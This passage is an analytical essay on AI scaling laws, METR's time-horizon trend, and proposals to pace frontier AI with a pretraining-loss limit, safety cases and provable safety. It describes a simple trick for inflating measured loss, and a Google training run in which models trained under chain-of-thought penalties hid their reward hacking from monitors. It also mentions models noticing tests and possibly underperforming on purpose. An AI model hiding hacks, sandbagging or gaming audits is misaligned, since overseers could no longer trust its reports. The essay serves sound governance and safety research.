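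Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, 2026, and METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The difference fits gw's account of a delay at OpenAI but doesn't rule out a general speed-up. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

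Tests of ability add another complication, because neither Epoch AI's Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break at the corresponding time. In a note dated December 5, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss hardly changes, and models can write as much as they need in the tests behind both indices. According to Techkoll's summary, the balance between token use and loss has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Scores could then have risen steadily, first mainly through better use of tokens and later through lower loss as well.

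METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The explanation fits the earlier finding that o3 far outscored GPT-4o at the same loss. But two factors in changing proportions could account for almost any pair of curves unless somebody measures the second factor separately. If the explanation is right, the break should appear when the index is recalculated with every model limited to equally short answers.

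### METR's task-length trend

METR's best-known trend has the opposite problem, in that the speed-up is well supported but the measuring instrument has run out. In 2025 Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. They modelled the chance that a model completes a task as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person. The constant h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls off with length. A model with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was around 50 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

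The original report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an article about a later update, *METR Time Horizons*, recalls that only six data points supported this at first, and that later models confirmed it, with a doubling about every 3.5 months. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes:

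| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(In the first row, both columns use old estimates for the earliest models.) The speed-up appears on both sets of tasks, but its size depends on which set is used. On the new tasks, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper.

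The time-horizon trend has had no new points since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people have completed only five of those under timed conditions. The law hasn't visibly broken, but nobody can check whether it still holds. METR now also reports its own index. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

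Close to the limit of the tasks, the analyst's choices also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates how far they move the horizons of recent models:

| Change | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the fitting program | down by up to 20% |
| Using other reasonable curves | down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
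| Capping task lengths at eight hours | down 10–15% |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | down perhaps 30%, very uncertain |
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | often a factor of two either way |

Fitting a curve this way can lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When the analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was shallow because it had to fit a few failures on easy tasks, and a shallower curve drops to 50 percent success at a longer task length.

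The doubling time is much steadier. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The doubling time depends on the slope of the trend line on a logarithmic graph, which stays the same if every horizon is too long by the same factor but changes if the proportional error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test for one error of the second kind, which would arise if METR's more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks.

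In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from data, rather than assuming, how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models' ability grew steadily, their time horizons would grow faster in that range, and the trend would seem to speed up even though ability was improving at the same rate.

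This may explain part of the fast rise in 2024, since GPT-4o's horizon was about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. It can't explain all of it, because METR's estimates also rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and that rise was entirely above the flat stretch. That is a doubling about every 3.7 months, though both estimates have wide intervals.

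Even strong evidence of a speed-up doesn't settle how ability will grow from here. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four different growth curves fitted the data about equally well. A straight line puts a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, while a steadily accelerating curve puts it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. Another of the four curves levels off and almost never reaches either horizon. Longer work also differs in kind from what METR tests. According to METR's note on the limitations of time horizons (2026), its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

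### Why a future break cannot be fitted

One might hope to build the possibility of a break into the formula from the start. In 2022 Caballero and colleagues proposed smoothly broken power laws, which join stretches with different slopes. With one break, the formula is

L = E + b C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

The loss above the floor falls as C^(−c₀) when compute is far below d, where the bracket is close to 1, and as C^(−(c₀ + c₁)) when compute is far above d. The constant f determines how gradual the change is, and each additional bracket adds another break. If c₁ is negative, the curve flattens after the break.

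The formula can describe many curves that a simple power law can't. But suppose a developer has trained models only up to some fraction of d. With c₁ at 0.3, the loss above the floor is lower than the unbroken law predicts by these amounts:

| Compute as a multiple of d | Sharp break (f = 0.2) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically nothing | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.00006% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 11% |
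| 1 | 4% | 19% |
| 10 | 50% | 51% |

If the largest run used a tenth of d, no realistic measurement would reveal the sharp break. Every large enough d and every moderate c₁ would fit the runs equally well, so the program could return almost any of these values. The gradual break does affect these runs, but a fit could account for much of the effect with a slightly different floor or exponent. The formula can therefore describe a break once there are data on both sides of it, and can sometimes help detect a gradual one early. To find a sharp break beyond the existing runs, the developer needs either a larger run or a derived theory whose dropped terms show where it fails.

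### Warning signs and lost confidence

How a developer should respond to a missed forecast depends on how surprising the miss is. If the developer's 95 percent intervals are right, one forecast in 20 will still miss, so a single miss is a reason to repeat the measurement. If the errors are also independent, two forecasts in a row should both miss only once in 400 pairs. Errors can also drift while staying inside the interval. If over- and underestimates are equally likely, five errors in a row will fall on the same side by chance one time in 16, and eight in a row one time in 128.

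Some warning signs appear before any forecast has failed:

| Warning sign | What to withdraw |
|---|---|
| The fitted constants drift as newer or larger models enter the fit | Extrapolations beyond the range where the constants agree |
| The data, recipe, tokenizer or test tasks change | The stated probability of the interval, even if no forecast has missed |
| Two measures that used to move together separate | Any claim about one that rests only on the other |
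| Models pass nearly all the hardest tasks | Any upper limit on what they can do |
| Several curves predict unseen data equally well but disagree about the target | Any interval narrower than the spread between them |

After a confirmed break, earlier forecasts no longer count as evidence about the size of later errors. If the new forecasts and the next one are exchangeable, the developer can use the rule about ranks to give a 75 percent interval after three forecasts, a 90 percent interval after nine, and a 95 percent interval after 19. OpenAI's record contains 13 base models over about four years. At that rate, 19 new forecasts would take nearly six years, and the recipe would almost certainly change again before then.

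## Resting a safety decision on an empirical law

A developer who uses a scaling law to plan a training run may lose money if the law fails. If a safety rule depends on the law, a dangerous model could get through when the law fails, and the rule itself may give people a reason to make it fail. The AI industry began to discuss such rules seriously in 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The paper uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of ability. This requires a way to measure ability, and in November Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss.

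### A limit on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly to support this proposal. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. Pachocki also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable over that range, and models to get better at noticing tests. Under the proposal, developers would therefore agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Later limits would have their own milestones.

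Loss has some advantages over training compute and benchmarks. A cap on training compute doesn't account for improvements in efficiency. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap at that level would have allowed them. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful as many benchmarks became obsolete.

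Pachocki's post also names four difficulties. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they are detached from the evaluations developers can act on, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Losses are hard to compare between companies' models mainly because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the surprise per token. If Anthropic's models used 20 percent more tokens, one that predicted text as well as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.84 would have a loss of 0.70 and would seem to have reached the limit. OpenAI researchers quickly replied that adjusting for this is not hard and that they were not yet making a specific proposal.

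Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how much a given drop in loss means. A drop from 0.72 to 0.70 closes a sixth of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but only about a twentieth if it is 0.30.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version of the proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In this version, companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think a third party could easily build a shared test dataset. The unknown floor and the missing link to evaluations matter for deciding when to slow down, and they think that time has already come. They worry more about progress after pretraining, because existing base models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

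Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, as summarised by 凤凰网科技, welcomes the idea but lists three drawbacks. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Developers could also easily make the loss worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures could accompany a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a time after training a new model before using internal models that advance the frontier to develop stronger AI.

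In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive phase of AI self-improvement by a year. They also raise the problem of overhang, which is progress that researchers have made but companies have not yet used. If a cap lasted a year while research continued at the pace OpenAI's record has shown since February, the next model's loss could drop by about 0.16 in one step when the cap ended. Someone not bound by the agreement could also steal the unused methods before then. Larsen and Dean still support the cap, because a delay does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would prefer to restrict research on better algorithms as well.

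Any limit on loss would also need a margin, because the critical window is narrow. At the rate Cotra, Denain and their co-author calculated for the period after February 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in under seven weeks. At the earlier rate, the same fall would have taken 11 months.

### The chain from loss to danger

A limit on loss is meant to prevent harm, but several steps lie between the two:

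| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The reported loss reflects how well the base model predicts text. | An auditor can measure this with a shared dataset. |
| Base models that predict text better have more general ability. | Measured, as a trend among past models. |
| The finished model's ability follows from the base model's. | Measured, and unreliable, as GPT-4o and o3 show. |
| More general ability brings particular dangerous abilities. | Partly measured, after the fact. |
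| Dangerous abilities lead to serious harm under present safeguards. | Mostly assumed. |
| Meeting the milestone makes a lower loss safe enough. | Assumed, and the milestone has no exact definition yet. |

Even where measurements exist, they mostly describe a general tendency. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation with the team behind that model, a team member says that lower loss brings intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". That may well be true, but a regulator cannot use it to predict whether the next 0.02 drop in loss will bring a harmless ability, such as writing better poetry, or a dangerous one, such as breaking into a power station.

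A model's loss doesn't cap its abilities, so a developer also can't promise that a model whose loss stays above the agreed limit will lack dangerous ones. The limit can still be worth having, because if pretraining is one of two main sources of new abilities, closing off that source slows progress.

### When people act on the measure

All the data on loss and ability come from a time when developers wanted the lowest loss they could get. Under a limit, some of them would want a high measured loss and a capable model. We can write

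measured loss = a − k × ability + g,

where a and k are constants and g stands for everything that changes the measured loss without changing ability. Loss has been a good guide to ability because nobody had any reason to make g large. A limit supplies the reason, and the old data cannot tell us how large g could become.

A developer could create a large gap between a model's measured loss and its true loss with little effort. Suppose the developer modifies the model so that at every step it assigns 5 percent of its probability to a meaningless extra token. The probability of every real token is multiplied by 0.95, so the loss rises by −ln 0.95, or 0.051. A model with a true loss of 0.66, well past the proposed window, would have a measured loss of 0.71. When customers use the model, the software ignores the extra token and scales the other probabilities back up, which restores the original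 model exactly.

An auditor would catch both this trick and the model without the letter Z mentioned earlier. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training programs and datasets, and briefly train the model further to reveal any abilities the developer has hidden. They also note that it would sometimes be unclear whether anyone was cheating. For example, a company might train its models to predict several tokens at once for good technical reasons, and end up with a worse loss on single tokens. In a reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise the loss while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage is easy but thinks that most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

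The relation can also weaken even if developers follow the rule. Suppose different training recipes that reach the same loss produce models whose scores on Epoch AI's index have a standard deviation of 5 points. If a developer tries 20 recipes that stay just above the loss limit and keeps the model with the best score, that model can be expected to score about 9 points above the average for its loss. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about eight months of progress.

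In 1975, when central banks were trying to control the economy through statistical relations, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that such relations tend to break down once they are used for control. Goodhart's law does not apply to every empirical law. The friction in a pipe, for example, does not depend on what the engineer wants. A measure is safe to use as a target if the only practical way to change it is to change the thing it stands for, and loss only partly meets this condition.

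Google accidentally produced a clear example with a different measure. Developers watch for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut that the task's designers did not intend. Models often mention such shortcuts in their written reasoning. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected this reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

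If the number of hacks grew in line with those signs, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone tracking only the wording would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The penalty was tested in a single small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

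Google's result matters for Pachocki's proposal because the milestone concerns this kind of monitor. A company could report fewer and fewer alarms as evidence that it should be allowed to cross the limit, when its models have only stopped mentioning what they do.

Developers can protect a measure by keeping it out of training and by comparing it with a second measure that nobody has optimised. They can also test how it fails when someone optimises against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this by measuring how far one could optimise against a reward model before true quality fell. For a loss limit, an auditor could give a team a month to make a model as capable as possible while keeping its measured loss at or above the limit. If the team gained 15 points on an index of ability, the limit would have to be strict enough to allow for a gain of at least that size.

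### An empirical law in a safety case

Many developers have committed to rules based on thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which abilities, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons, would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. Tests then inform decisions about development and release. Sixteen companies made such if-then commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Open Philanthropy points out that these commitments rely on accurate evaluations.

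Developers can only test a model that already exists, and by then someone may have stolen it or the company's own staff may be using it. An empirical law can help developers decide whether to train the model at all. A safety case that relies on the law has to state the claim, the range over which the law has held, the margin for error, what the developer will monitor, and what would make the developer withdraw the claim.

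Suppose a company wants to train a new model under its existing security and monitoring. Outside reviewers have agreed that these are sufficient for a model that completes at most 20 percent of a set of simulated cyberattacks. In six earlier models made by the same recipe, the share of attacks completed followed the curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(20(L − 0.66))),

where L is the pretraining loss. The company's scaling law forecasts a loss of 0.78 for the new model, which gives a score of 8 percent. The safety case might then look like this:

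| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The finished model will complete at most 20 percent of the attacks. |
| Range | Six models with the same recipe and losses from 0.80 to 0.95. |
| Margin | 0.01 for errors in the loss forecast and 0.03 for better reinforcement learning. |
| Monitoring | An auditor measures the loss during training, and the score on fresh tasks before staff use the model. |
| Withdrawal | The loss falls below 0.77, the score exceeds 17 percent, or the company changes the data, the recipe or the amount of reinforcement learning. |

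The margin of 0.01 is the largest amount by which the loss of any of the company's nine earlier models fell below its forecast. If these forecasts and the new one are exchangeable, the new model's loss will be at least 0.77 with 90 percent probability. The other margin treats an improvement in reinforcement learning as if it lowered the loss by a further 0.03. Together the margins lower the effective loss to 0.74 and raise the predicted score to 17 percent, which is still below the threshold. The auditor also has to allow for the drop in loss that often occurs when developers lower the learning rate near the end of training. Because of this drop, a reading of 0.78 earlier in the run may mean that the finished model's loss will be below 0.77.

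The weakest step is the allowance for reinforcement learning. The allowance is equivalent to lowering the loss by 0.03, and the claim fails if the true figure is above 0.041. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.02 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index score was 10 points higher. At that rough rate, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o at the same loss was equivalent to a reduction of about 0.044. A company that had written this safety case just before reasoning models arrived could therefore have been wrong, even with a perfect loss forecast. The curve is also uncertain, because the new model lies outside the range of the six earlier ones. The 90 percent covers only the loss forecast, so nobody can justify a probability for the claim as a whole.

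The forecast remains useful after training because the company can compare it with the test result. A score of 30 percent would show that the law had underestimated the model's ability, which is the more dangerous error. A score of 1 percent would also be a reason to investigate, because the law predicted at least 8 percent. Either the law is wrong, the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or the model deliberately did badly.

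In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases can be relied on this heavily. He objects that they usually govern only whether a company may deploy a model, which does not stop thieves from taking its methods, and that they may stop a company too late. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He therefore expects the cases to depend on unprincipled judgements made under strong commercial pressure, and companies to carry on as before with a stamp of approval.

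The cyberattack example partly supports this, since the 20 percent threshold and the 0.03 allowance are both judgements. But because they are visible, a critic can show that o3 exceeded the allowance and demand a larger one. It is much harder to challenge a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously. Westover would rather start with simpler restrictions, such as a rule that companies may not use a model for AI research until it is six months old. This rule needs no forecast of what the model can do, so it also holds back safe models.

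### Proof relative to a world model

A more ambitious response is to demand a proof instead of relying on trends in AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that the main alternatives are inadequate for powerful systems and propose an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

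For example, an AI might control the heater of a chemical tank that must never exceed 100 degrees. Engineers have found that at full power the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute, that it does not rise when the heater is off, and that the thermometer is accurate to within 1 degree. These three facts form the world model. A small program reads the thermometer every minute and lets the AI use the heater only if the reading is 97 or less.

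If the reading is 97 or less, the true temperature is at most 98, so a minute later it is at most 100. If the reading is higher, the heater stays off and the temperature does not rise. This proves that a tank that starts below 100 degrees never exceeds 100.

This is a worst-case bound. It holds whatever the AI does, even if the AI is far more intelligent than its designers, recognises every test and is trying to make the tank explode. Nobody needs to know the AI's loss or understand its weights. Statistical testing cannot offer a comparable guarantee. A simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust its author. The AI systems that settled the Navier–Stokes question suggest that finding proofs is becoming much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024.

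Critics mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that it can be applied to the cases that matter. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argues that the most concerning AI threats are too complex to model. Proving that a chatbot will not help anyone make a poison would require a model of what its users already know and what they will do with its answers. Writing the specification is also difficult, because nobody has a definition of dangerous advice as exact as "below 100 degrees", and any harm the definition omits would be permitted. A very strict specification is easier to prove but may allow the AI to do hardly anything useful.

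Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be complete. Its writers can make cautious assumptions, such as the fastest possible heating in the tank example, and assign ranges or probabilities to whatever is uncertain. They can also start with narrow tasks and use AI systems to help write the models. This is a good reply for tanks, power grids and much software. But nobody has come close to writing an adequate model for open conversation with the public, and wide ranges alone won't help if they include outcomes in which almost any answer could cause harm.

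Even a successful proof depends on empirical laws, because its world model is itself an effective theory, and the proof's guarantee holds only where that theory does. The limit of 2 degrees a minute came from measurements under certain conditions. If somebody fills the tank with a different chemical that releases its own heat, the temperature may rise by 5 degrees a minute with the heater off. The tank then overheats, even though the proof is still logically valid.

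We can put a number on this. If the specification holds whenever the world model is accurate, then

P(harm) ≤ P(the world model is wrong).

Suppose engineers check the model's three assumptions on a million randomly chosen minutes of operation and find no violation. By the 3/n rule, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the assumptions fail in at most 3 of every million minutes. From those measurements alone, they can't give a better bound on harm, even though the proof itself leaves no room for error, and a more elaborate proof would not improve the bound.

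The world model may also be less accurate about the plans an intelligent system chooses than it was in the tests. If an AI searches through thousands of plans for the most profitable one that the verifier accepts, it will tend to find plans that look good because the world model is wrong about them. The same selection effect makes a loss limit less reliable when developers choose the best of 20 recipes, and it can occur here even if the AI has no intent to deceive.

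In computer security, for example, proofs that one program cannot alter another's data usually assume that memory keeps whatever was last written to it. In 2014 researchers showed that on many memory chips, reading the same rows repeatedly and quickly could flip bits in neighbouring rows. Ordinary programs almost never do this, so years of normal use had given little sign of the problem, but an attacker could do it on purpose. The reasoning in the proofs was valid, but engineers had to correct the model of the hardware.

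Someone who relies on a proof therefore still has to check whether the world model's assumptions hold. If they hold in the tank, two readings a minute apart can differ by at most 4 degrees, 2 from real heating and 2 from thermometer error. A larger rise proves that an assumption is false, and a safety system can then start emergency cooling. But a runaway reaction may already be too fast to stop, so the engineers would need to set the cutoff well below 97 degrees. To decide how far below, they would have to measure how quickly such reactions develop.
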